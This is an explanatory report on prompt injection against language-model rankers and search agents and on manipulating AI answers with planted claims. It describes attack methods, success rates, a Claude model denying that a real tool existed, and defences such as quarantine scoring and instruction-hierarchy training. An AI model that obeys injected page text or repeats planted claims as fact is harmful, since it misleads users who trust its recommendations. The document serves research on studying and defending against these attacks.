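| Pairwise, all pairs in both orders | 90 | 18 | One comparison between the injected page and a rival |
| Setwise, groups of four, to find the top page | 3 | up to 3 | Which of four pages moves up |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | The order of all ten pages |

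Models can now accept much longer prompts, which encourages designs that show them more pages at once. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, put every remaining candidate in each prompt and ask for both the best and the worst, so ranking ten pages takes only five prompts. After each reply, the program fixes those two pages' places in the ranking and removes them from the pool, so a rival page that the model wrongly calls the worst is never compared again. Li and colleagues measured speed and ranking quality but did not test injections.

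Pointwise ranking limits the damage to other pages, but Qin and colleagues explain that it needs scores that are comparable across separate prompts, which are difficult for models to produce. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, found that scoring items one at a time produced worse rankings, though it also avoided listwise ranking's sensitivity to the order of the candidates. With listwise ranking, they could get an irrelevant item into the top five in up to 57% of cases by trying 50 different orders, without changing any of the text.

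Reading pages separately doesn't make the score reliable either. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted an unrelated sentence containing no instruction into relevant passages, and GPT-4o still gave 53% of them a perfect relevance score.

### Experiments on language-model rankers

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, measured how often injected instructions change a model's comparisons of passages. They used passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade passages for relevance. For most combinations of model, ranking method and attack, they made about 4,000 comparisons, each with an injected instruction in a less relevant passage. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose that passage or ranked it first.

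The tests covered two types of instruction. A task-replacing instruction replaces the relevance judgment with a simpler task that leads the model to select the attacker's passage. A criteria-changing instruction keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's passage wins. Both types often succeeded in more than 90% of comparisons, and the criteria-changing type reached 99.9% or more in nearly every test against GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model.

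Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment and added more models and subjects. Their pairwise and setwise results differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. They also found that an error in the original task-replacing instruction for listwise ranking had caused invalid replies, so the table leaves out that combination. The table gives the replication's attack success rates, in per cent, on the 2019 passages.

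| Model | Pairwise, task-replacing | Pairwise, criteria-changing | Setwise, task-replacing | Setwise, criteria-changing | Listwise, criteria-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | no valid replies |

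These rates are far above the few per cent that Khodayari and colleagues found with real web injections. One reason is that the injected instruction was written for ranking and asks for the kind of reply the ranking prompt already expects, such as the letter of a passage, whereas many injections on the web ask for junk. The passages are also short, averaging 56 words, so an instruction makes up a large part of what the model reads.

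Yin and colleagues found some evidence that attacks succeed less often on longer texts. They repeated the tests on four specialised collections, covering medicine, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries. Attacks succeeded most often on the encyclopedia entries, which average 50 words, and less often on arguments of about 290 words than on medical texts of about 160. The scientific claims did not fit this pattern, and the collections differ in ways other than length, but most web pages are longer than any of these texts.

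A small test by Qian and colleagues on real web pages also produced much weaker effects. They took Google's top ten pages for each of ten popular searches and injected an instruction to change the ranking criteria into the page that the model had ranked last. A completely successful attack would have moved that page up nine places. It moved up an average of about 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with the larger Llama-3-70B, across 11 wordings of the ranking prompt. Ten searches are too few for a precise estimate, but an attack that succeeds in nearly every short comparison evidently doesn't guarantee first place among full web pages.

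The two sets of results also disagree about the effect of model size, so an operator can't choose a safe ranker by size alone. In the main experiments, larger models were generally more susceptible, particularly to criteria-changing instructions. Qian and colleagues link this to instruction following, since a model that applies the operator's definition of relevance more faithfully may do the same with an attacker's. On the real pages, however, the larger Llama model resisted better, and Khodayari and colleagues found that the smallest models complied most. The replication also found exceptions. Qwen3-0.6B followed criteria-changing instructions in 75% of pairwise comparisons, while the 1.7B version followed them in only 3%.

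Architecture made a clearer difference. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right and then continue it. Flan-T5, a family of Google models from 2022, has an encoder that reads the entire input in both directions before a decoder writes the reply. Across pairwise and setwise tests, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 46% on Gemma-3-4B and 56% on Qwen3-1.7B, which are decoder-only models of similar size.

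Flan-T5-XL ranked about as well as Llama-3.1-8B without an attack, and injections barely changed its results, so its low attack success rate doesn't come from an inability to rank. Gemma-3-1B also had a low rate, but it ranked worse than an ordinary keyword search even without an attack. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading the input in both directions makes the end of it less influential, and that Flan-T5's training on damaged text may help it detect passages that don't fit. They didn't test either explanation. Flan-T5 failed to produce a valid listwise ranking even from clean passages, so part of its resistance may come from following fewer kinds of instruction. The mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each token, gave no protection.

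Yin and colleagues tested the effect on a whole results page by having 15 models rerank the top 100 passages for each search with the setwise method. They measured quality with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top of the first ten. When they injected instructions into every passage that human assessors had marked irrelevant, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.295, well below the 0.506 of the keyword search that had supplied the candidates. Without the two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

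An attack on that scale is unlikely in practice, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker would need to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit them all. A shop that wants to sell kettles controls one page and wants that page to rank first. If it wrongly does, nDCG@10 may fall only a little, since the other nine results can still be good. An operator who monitors only average ranking quality could therefore miss the attack.

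Neither study tested pointwise ranking. Yin and colleagues left it out because Qian's attacks target comparisons. The case for pointwise ranking is therefore based on its structure, with no measured success rate to compare with those in the table. Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injections.

### Does an injected page reach the model?

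In these experiments the researchers gave the model the altered passage directly. On the web, a search engine must first retrieve the page, and adding an instruction changes the text it matches against the query. The same four researchers examined this step in a second study, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers built a product search from Amazon listings. A conventional retriever found candidates, the language model Qwen3-8B reranked the top ten, and the same model then recommended three of the best five. They ran 200 searches with each of two retrievers, one that matches keywords and one that matches meaning. In each search they altered the product that normally came tenth after reranking. Without an attack, that product would never reach the recommendation stage, so any recommendation of it meant the attack had succeeded.

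They tried seven published attacks of three types. One adds a fixed criteria-changing instruction. Three have a language model write and revise the added text. Three use calculations inside the target model to find strings of words that raise a product's rank, which requires full access to that model. The table averages the results over the attacks of each type and both retrievers.

| Type of attack | Reached the reranker | Reached the recommending model | Recommended |
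|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Text written by a language model | 92% | 57% | 47% |
| Strings found by calculation | 75% | 4% | 1% |

Earlier studies had usually given the altered listing directly to the recommending model, and the strongest attacks had succeeded about 80% of the time. In the full system, the retrieval stage dropped about a fifth of all altered products. It dropped products with the fixed instruction most often, because the instruction's generic wording made the listing a weaker match for the search. When Yin and colleagues guaranteed retrieval but kept the other stages, the fixed instruction succeeded 44% of the time, about three times its rate in the full system.

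The reranker removed some attacks by dropping half of the candidates before the recommending model could read them. But it was also a language model that read the injected text, so it promoted many of the altered products. With retrieval guaranteed, adding the reranker raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 percentage points, and limiting its output to five products lowered the rate by only 4.6 points. A second model in a pipeline therefore gives an injection another chance to work, unless that model resists it.

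The fixed instruction also worked more often when the altered product already ranked fairly well. It succeeded 29% of the time, instead of 15%, when the product normally came sixth, just outside the five that reached the recommending model.

The 15% figure may be low for some systems. In the replication, Qwen3-8B followed criteria-changing instructions in 38% of listwise trials, compared with 97% for the 14B and 32B versions. A larger reranker might promote more of the altered products it received, but it couldn't promote the 41% that the retriever had already lost. The retriever might also lose fewer altered pages when searching the web. Yin and colleagues used only product titles and bullet points, and an added sentence changes the overall wording of a long page much less than that of a short listing.

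Many shopping sites also rank products by ratings, brand reputation and past sales, which are harder for an attacker to fake than a description. Even if an injected page reaches the model, the model may not follow the instruction. In the tests for *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected pages with injections reached the top five results of an undefended search system, but the researchers confirmed no case in which either of two small models followed the instruction.

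Yin and colleagues also tested three ready-made detectors on the altered listings. Each missed most types of attack, and none reliably caught the two most successful methods. A small detector trained on examples from 104 searches found nearly all the attacks, but wrongly flagged about 3% of clean listings in a test with equal numbers of clean and altered ones. That error rate is tolerable for a shortlist of ten products, but across a whole crawl, where about 8 pages per million contain a known type of injection, it would produce roughly 30,000 false alarms for every 8 real cases.

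## Can a page mislead a model without giving it instructions?

A planted claim, such as the second reviewer's invented safety award, can mislead a model that follows its operator's instructions exactly. If an assistant recommends the kettle because of the award, its answer is wrong only because the evidence is false. A filter that looks for commands won't catch the claim because it contains none, and the page alone can't establish whether the award exists.

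In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested a planted claim on the live web. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that a post on one's own website could change what chatbots tell other people. He spent 20 minutes writing an article that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was an easy target because almost nobody searches for it. A false claim about kettles would have to compete with thousands of other pages.

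### Generative engine optimisation

Companies have paid for search-engine optimisation for decades to get their pages ranked higher. Generative engine optimisation applies the same idea to AI answers by writing and placing web content so that a model will select, cite and repeat it. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024. They showed that rewriting a document, for instance by adding citations and statistics, could make it considerably more visible in generated answers.

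*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main hostile versions, which followed quickly. In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju used specially chosen text strings to push a product up a model's recommendations. That same year, Pfrommer and colleagues used injected instructions to change the order of sources in conversational search engines, and their attacks also worked on products in public use. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr biased answers from Bing Copilot and Perplexity with what they called "preference manipulation". These studies mixed instructions, odd strings and ordinary persuasion, so they did not establish how much a plain false statement could do without instructions or odd strings.

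### SearchGEO

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* with a test framework called SearchGEO. Its 44 questions are split evenly between health, finance, legal matters and consumer technology. A model could answer each question with a recommendation, such as an antivirus program, and each comes with a reference answer and a brand for the attacker to promote.

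The researchers saved real Google results for every question. When a model searched, a program returned the ten saved results with either the first one or the first three replaced by planted ones. The model could search again, and follow-up searches that strayed from the topic went to live Google and returned no planted results. Each of 13 models answered every question once with unaltered results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation. None of the 572 answers based on unaltered results recommended the attacker's brand, so any recommendation of it under attack must have come from the planted text.

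The table gives the attack success rate, which here means the share of answers that recommended the brand.

| Manipulation | What the search returned | Average of 13 models | Highest for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A page with a command to AI systems in parts visitors don't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false fact | The same page with a false statement in place of the command | 2.4% | 18.2% |
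| Snippet only | A search snippet with a claim that its page never mentions | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One result that looks like an institution or an expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparent consensus | Three results of different kinds that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

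Hidden instructions worked in 2 of 572 answers, while false facts hidden in exactly the same places on the page worked in 14. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because 8 of the 14 came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between hidden text of either kind and openly planted evidence is much larger and appears in nearly every model. Chen and colleagues think this is because developers have trained models to recognise and refuse instructions in fetched text, and planted evidence contains none.

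The snippet result is directly relevant to declared metadata because a publisher can use a page's meta description to influence its snippet, the short summary under a search result's title. In this condition, the snippet promoted the brand but the page did not mention it. Only 7 of 572 answers recommended the brand, which is reassuring for a system that reads descriptions alongside pages. The result is little evidence about an index that keeps only the description, because the models also had the page's text and nine other results.

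To find out why several sources worked better than one, the researchers varied the number of planted results shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two seemingly unrelated sources and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional source two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted results down the list. The success rate rose because the sources appeared to agree independently, although a single attacker had supplied them all.

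Across all six manipulations, the success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash, with the second-lowest rate, 0.8%, against GPT-5.4-mini. Claude often described the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training.

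Claude and GPT-5.4-mini both failed in a smaller test, where users asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. With clean search results, Claude denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or its add-on system was real. With planted results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate because it rejects too much, or because it happens to know the subjects in the test.

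The averages also leave out partial effects. In 15% of the cases where a citation chain failed to produce a recommendation, the answer still moved towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's page reaches the top of the first search. That isn't guaranteed, since Yin and colleagues' product search dropped about a fifth of altered listings before any model read them. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers in SearchGEO, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same grades on a sample, but nobody regraded the full set. Each percentage for a single model and manipulation comes from 44 answers, so one answer changes it by 2.3 points.

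### The same models in a different order

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected real search results, mostly Chinese, for questions about 225 products. In the top three pages for each question, they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. Twelve models then recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 49.8%. This is nearly the opposite of what an operator might conclude, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is safe and Gemini 3 Flash is not.

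The difference in design probably explains much of this. SearchGEO's planted pages were new pages written to promote something, so a model could discount them as promotion and use the other pages. Luo and Chen's pages were genuine apart from the brand name and had none of the usual signs of promotion. Swapping the name also moved evidence from the real brand to the fake one. Language seems to matter less. When the researchers repeated part of the test in English, eight of the twelve models stayed within ten percentage points of their Chinese rate.

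Models were misled less often when they already had knowledge of the market. The invented brand misled them in 82% of cases for restaurants, 30% for home appliances such as kettles and 23% for phones and computers. Two models that Luo and Chen ran with and without extra reasoning were misled more often with it, by 9 and 18 percentage points. Misled answers also tended to include made-up support for the fake brand, such as community discussions that appeared in none of the pages.

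A single altered page misled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it was at the top of the list, but had almost no effect between second and tenth place. SearchGEO found that position didn't matter, but it tested groups of three planted results, which may explain the disagreement.

Luo and Chen also tried adding a promotional paragraph to a page without changing the rest. This was the weakest of their methods on average, apparently because the real brands still on the page counted in their own favour. It is also the method closest to what the kettle reviewer can do.

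### A sentence on someone else's page

Research agents give that reviewer a further advantage. They break a question into many searches, and Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often return the same few pages. The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users create the content. One video came up for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

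An attacker therefore only needs to add a comment to a page that keeps coming up for the topic, and doesn't have to guess the user's question. To test this without changing real web pages, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the agents' search results. For each topic, they picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added to its search snippet about 13 words promoting an invented product or service.

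| Agent | Altered text returned | Report cited the page | Report mentioned the invented name | Mentioned it, when the text was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The last column covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, between 22% and 37% of reports mentioned the invented name. Citation is a separate outcome, because a report can cite the page for something else without mentioning the invented name. When the search returned the altered text, Co-STORM always cited the page, STORM cited it in 73% of cases, and OmniThink cited it in 60%.

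Adding words directly to a search snippet favours the attacker, because a real search engine chooses which part of a page to show and might not choose a new comment. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the agents received whole Reddit threads from an archive, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, and in 30% to 53% of those where the agent received the planted text.

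The subject made a large difference. When STORM received the altered text, it always mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers also didn't measure how often moderators would delete such comments before an agent read them. They couldn't attack commercial agents without polluting the live web, but they did find that user-written sites supplied 12% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 3 of the 748 cited by OpenAI's Deep Research.

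Screening for unusual text didn't help. Standard detectors flag passages to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted sentences were more fluent than the real comments, so such a filter would have removed the honest users' comments first.

The simplest defence is to drop user-written sites altogether. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, which didn't search for replacements and so used 10.2 addresses per question instead of 12.5. They conclude that the reports got worse, but the average quality score from a grading model fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the variety of sources fell slightly. They argue that these measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and barely capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone who has owned a kettle for three years knows things the manufacturer won't publish, but their experiment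 doesn't show how much such knowledge is worth.

### Claims and instructions in a ranked list

The invented names in these tests had no reputation. A real business trying to outrank its competitors has an easier task. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They asked two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tour operators in named cities, and saved the pages the models found. For each list, they chose a business that was missing or in last place, and a page that mentioned it. Sonnet 5 also acted as the attacker in every trial, including those against itself. It edited the saved page, received the new ranking and tried again, up to 20 times, while the other pages stayed the same.

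The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. It never did when the researchers replayed the unedited pages 160 times. When they replayed each successful edit in ten new sessions, the business kept first place 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

Their 23 editing techniques included both planted claims and injected instructions. In visible text, claims and ready-made rankings reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for instructions. Sonnet sometimes flagged an instruction as an attack and named the page it came from, but the researchers saw no such consistent response to claims.

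Claims planted in metadata also worked. Anthropic's fetch tool put a page's meta tags at the start of the text it returned, and 101 of the 110 saved pages had some. Claims planted there reached first place in 9 of 16 trials, although visitors to the page would not have seen them. That rate is much higher than SearchGEO's 1.2% for snippets, but the SIREN attacker could keep revising the claim until it worked.

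Those revisions matter a great deal, since only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded at the first attempt. In the runs that covered all 23 techniques, no first attempt succeeded against Sonnet 5, but 26% of trials had succeeded by the twentieth. A test with one fixed text per question, such as SearchGEO, can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps revising. However, a real attacker wouldn't have the same set of competing pages to practise on each time. The study covers only four questions and one company's models, and the edits could include false statements, so it doesn't show how much a business could gain from truthful edits alone.

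In one recorded run, when a tour operator was in second place, Sonnet attributed a false rating to the business with the words "markets itself as". Once the operator reached first place, Sonnet stated the same rating as fact, so a reader would no longer know that it was the business's own claim.

### The trade in placements

These were all simulations, but people already sell the service. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that moderators of a Reddit biohacking forum had accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements. When the search results included a planted comment, an invented compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

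The most detailed study of the trade comes from China. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two promotional articles for a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, then used the accounts that published them to trace others. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid placements. That number is an estimate, since the researchers know only that their own two articles were paid for. Among the lesser-known clients, 96% of placements promoted ordinary goods and services. The typical account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. Ranked lists of products grew from 16% of placements there in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants began to search the web.

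Tang and colleagues then put buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the relevant client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68%.

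The study shows that assistants find and cite this material in ordinary use, but it can't show that the placements caused the 52%. Clients who had bought more articles did not appear in answers more often. A client appeared in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of other answers, but a good product would also appear in both cited pages and answers.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

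Generative engine optimisation ranges from adding useful information to planting false claims, and most of it falls somewhere in between. The kettle shop could add a measured boiling time to its page, which would inform shoppers and give a model a better reason to cite the page, or it could invent a safety award.

Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation differ "in intent rather than mechanism". By their definition, a rewritten page can be an attack even if every statement on it is still true, provided that someone rewrote it with malicious aims. But readers can't tell an author's aims from the page alone, and this limits the defence Li and colleagues propose. It trains a reranker to place an original page above a rewritten copy, then gives the answering model written guidance on which sources to trust. Together these cut the average success of seven rewriting methods from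 50% to 6%. But the training examples record only that someone optimised the page, so an honest shop that used the same tools would presumably be ranked lower too. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which builds a test set for detecting optimised pages, has the same limit, because detecting that a page was optimised doesn't show that its claims are false.

Truth and disclosure are better tests than intent because someone outside the company can check them. Disclosure matters even when the claims are true. Fifty accounts that praise the kettle on the shop's behalf may each write accurate sentences, but together they give the false impression that fifty people independently formed the same opinion. This impression appears to have a large effect. In SearchGEO's results for Gemini 3 Flash, three apparently unrelated sources succeeded about twice as often as one.

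Chinese regulators already approach the matter this way. According to Tang and colleagues, China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 guide applies that rule to unlabelled online promotion. In March 2026 a national television broadcast showed a service getting major assistants to recommend an invented product within days. The internet regulator then began a campaign against misuse of AI, and one of its bulletins listed malicious marketing of this kind as a form of data poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the governance of generative engine optimisation, also argues for disclosure rules. Search engines have their own rules against manipulation and check some of what publishers declare.

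But disclosing who made a claim doesn't show whether it is true. Everything in the kettle's JSON-LD block is openly the shop's statement about its own product, and the shop could list the imaginary award there too.

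## How far can a pipeline protect a model that reads whole pages?

An index can still have a model read the whole kettle page, including the reviews, and try to protect that model. It can clean the page first, use a model trained to ignore instructions in fetched text, or restrict what the model's output can affect. Cleaning and training make a successful injection less likely. Restrictions can completely prevent some results, such as a web page causing an agent to send an email, but they can't prevent a false value in the page's own record.

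### Cleaning the page first

The simplest cleaning step removes text that visitors can't see. Khodayari and colleagues found that visitors couldn't see most of the injections in HTML elements, so a pipeline that passed on only visible text would stop most of the injections that now survive conversion to plain text.

A pipeline can find hidden text by loading the page in a browser and applying rules about colour, size and position, though each rule catches only the trick it describes. It can also run text recognition on a screenshot of the page, which leaves out anything that isn't visible. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested several tools on PDF files containing white or tiny text. ChatGPT, the PyMuPDF library and Mistral's text-recognition tool extracted the hidden words from the PDF itself. Mistral's tool missed them when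 given an image of the page. Google's Gemini, which seems to read PDFs as images, also missed them.

Taking screenshots of 100 million pages takes far more computing than stripping out tags. It also misses text that a shopper could reach with a click, such as delivery charges behind a closed tab. The kettle reviewer's passage still gets through because it is visible on the page. At best, the model reads roughly what a visitor reads, so a moderator has a chance of noticing the passage.

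Quarantine goes further and withholds a suspicious page from the model. *SearchInject*, a system that researchers mostly at Google described in November 2026, does this between the search engine and the model that writes the answer. For each of the top 100 results, a program calculates how relevant the page is to the search (r), how much it looks like search spam, with signs such as repeated keywords and copied text (a), and how much its wording resembles instructions (i). It then combines these into a risk score:

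risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the program learns b and the five weights from labelled examples. The two products allow spam and instruction-like wording to count differently on a page that ranks well. The program skips any page that scores above about 0.974 and moves the next one up, until it has ten pages. The researchers chose that threshold on a separate set of searches, to catch as many attack pages as possible while withholding at most 0.5% of clean results.

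They tested the system with 300 searches of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each search, they built four pages containing an injected instruction: one with search terms stuffed into its title, one written to match that search, one that nearly copied a relevant abstract, and one with search terms hidden in its metadata. The table gives the share of these pages that reached the top ten.

| Search method | Without quarantine | With quarantine |
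|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword formula | 94% | 16% |
| Latent semantic analysis, which compares patterns of word use | 85% | 14% |
| A mixture of the two | 92% | 15% |

Search quality hardly changed. With BM25, nDCG@10 fell from 0.660 to 0.658, the largest drop of the three.

The test used new searches and instructions, but all four ways of building a page had appeared during development. The results therefore don't show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of page or an attacker who had studied the system. Some instructions got through much more often than average. With the mixed search method, half of the pages whose instructions were phrased as questions about sentiment still reached the top ten.

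Checking for signs of search spam seems to have helped a great deal. A version that looked only for instructions left 42% of attack pages in the top ten, while one that looked only for spam left 14% but removed so many good pages that nDCG@10 fell by 0.11. The kettle page was written by an honest shop and may not look like spam, so the program would have to catch the reviewer's passage mainly by its wording.

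On new searches, the system wrongly withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results. If that rate holds near the top of the list, about one search in 17 would lose a clean page from its first ten results. *SearchInject* warns that a low average can hide a publisher whose pages the system repeatedly withholds. Even a correct decision can be unfair, because a shop could lose its place in the results for something a reviewer wrote.

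A more precise filter would remove only the suspicious passage. PromptLocate, a 2026 method, is designed to find the contaminated part of a document so that software can keep the rest. Gemini sometimes answers without the suspicious part of the material and sometimes uses none of the material, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*.

### Teaching the model what to ignore

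Developers first tried to mark fetched text so that a model could tell it from the operator's instructions. In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed several ways to do this, which they called spotlighting. In one, software replaces the spaces in the fetched text with an unusual character, so that every line of the kettle page looks different from the operator's prompt. In their own tests, marking the text cut attack success rates from over 50% to under 2%, but it did not force the model to treat marked text differently from the operator's instructions.

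Training strengthens that habit. Also in 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's first, the user's second and anything in a tool's results last. StruQ (2025) uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data, and trains the model on examples where the correct answer ignores an instruction in the data. SecAlign (2025) pairs two answers to each such example and trains the model to prefer the one that does the operator's task over the one that obeys the injection.

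StruQ comes close to a parameterised query in that its software deletes the reserved markers from incoming data, so a page can't forge the boundary. But only training keeps the model from following instructions inside the data, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests this can fail because the style of a passage can affect the model more than the tag around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that many published defences fail under adaptive testing, in which an attacker keeps revising an attack in response to the defence.

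Developers have responded by making the training continuous. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated systems, paid outside researchers and public reports. A program generates variants of each attack, and Google uses some variants to retrain its defences and keeps others for testing. It then runs the attacks against products such as Gmail with and without each change to the defences. Gavish reports that Gemini has become much better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rates.

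### How well current models resist

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan selected 1,804 injections that people had written against leading models in public competitions and that also worked well on other models. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

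| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operated a screen. In tool use, the category closest to fetching a web page, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

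The test conditions differed between developers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against injection, but with filters that pass some requests to an older model, as happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The older model was about as resistant, so the filters probably didn't distort the result much. Gray Swan apparently tested other developers' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those had. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, since attackers had tailored their attacks to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the table therefore measures resistance to attacks designed for other models.

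Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 1 − 0.996¹⁵, or about 5.8%. The measured figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, so repetition helped attackers nearly as much as it would if attempts were independent.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate more than doubled in the later test, which included 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Other test conditions may have changed too, but operators evidently shouldn't rely on a fixed score for long.

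Anthropic's own browser tests show the fastest improvement. In June 2026 VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against an earlier Claude model across 129 browser environments, before safeguards engaged. With Opus 5 in Anthropic's software, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. Part of that drop may come from the software around the model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results, which use a different scale, for three versions of GPT-5.6, a model OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks written by an automated attacker succeeded against one version, Sol, about 0.05% of the time. Instructions in web pages, emails and other material that the models received through tools succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. VentureBeat found that Google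 gave no such figure in its launch materials for Gemini 3. It also explains that the companies' published figures can't be used to rank them, because one company may report resistance to known attacks on a single product while another reports success rates for an attacker that keeps adapting.

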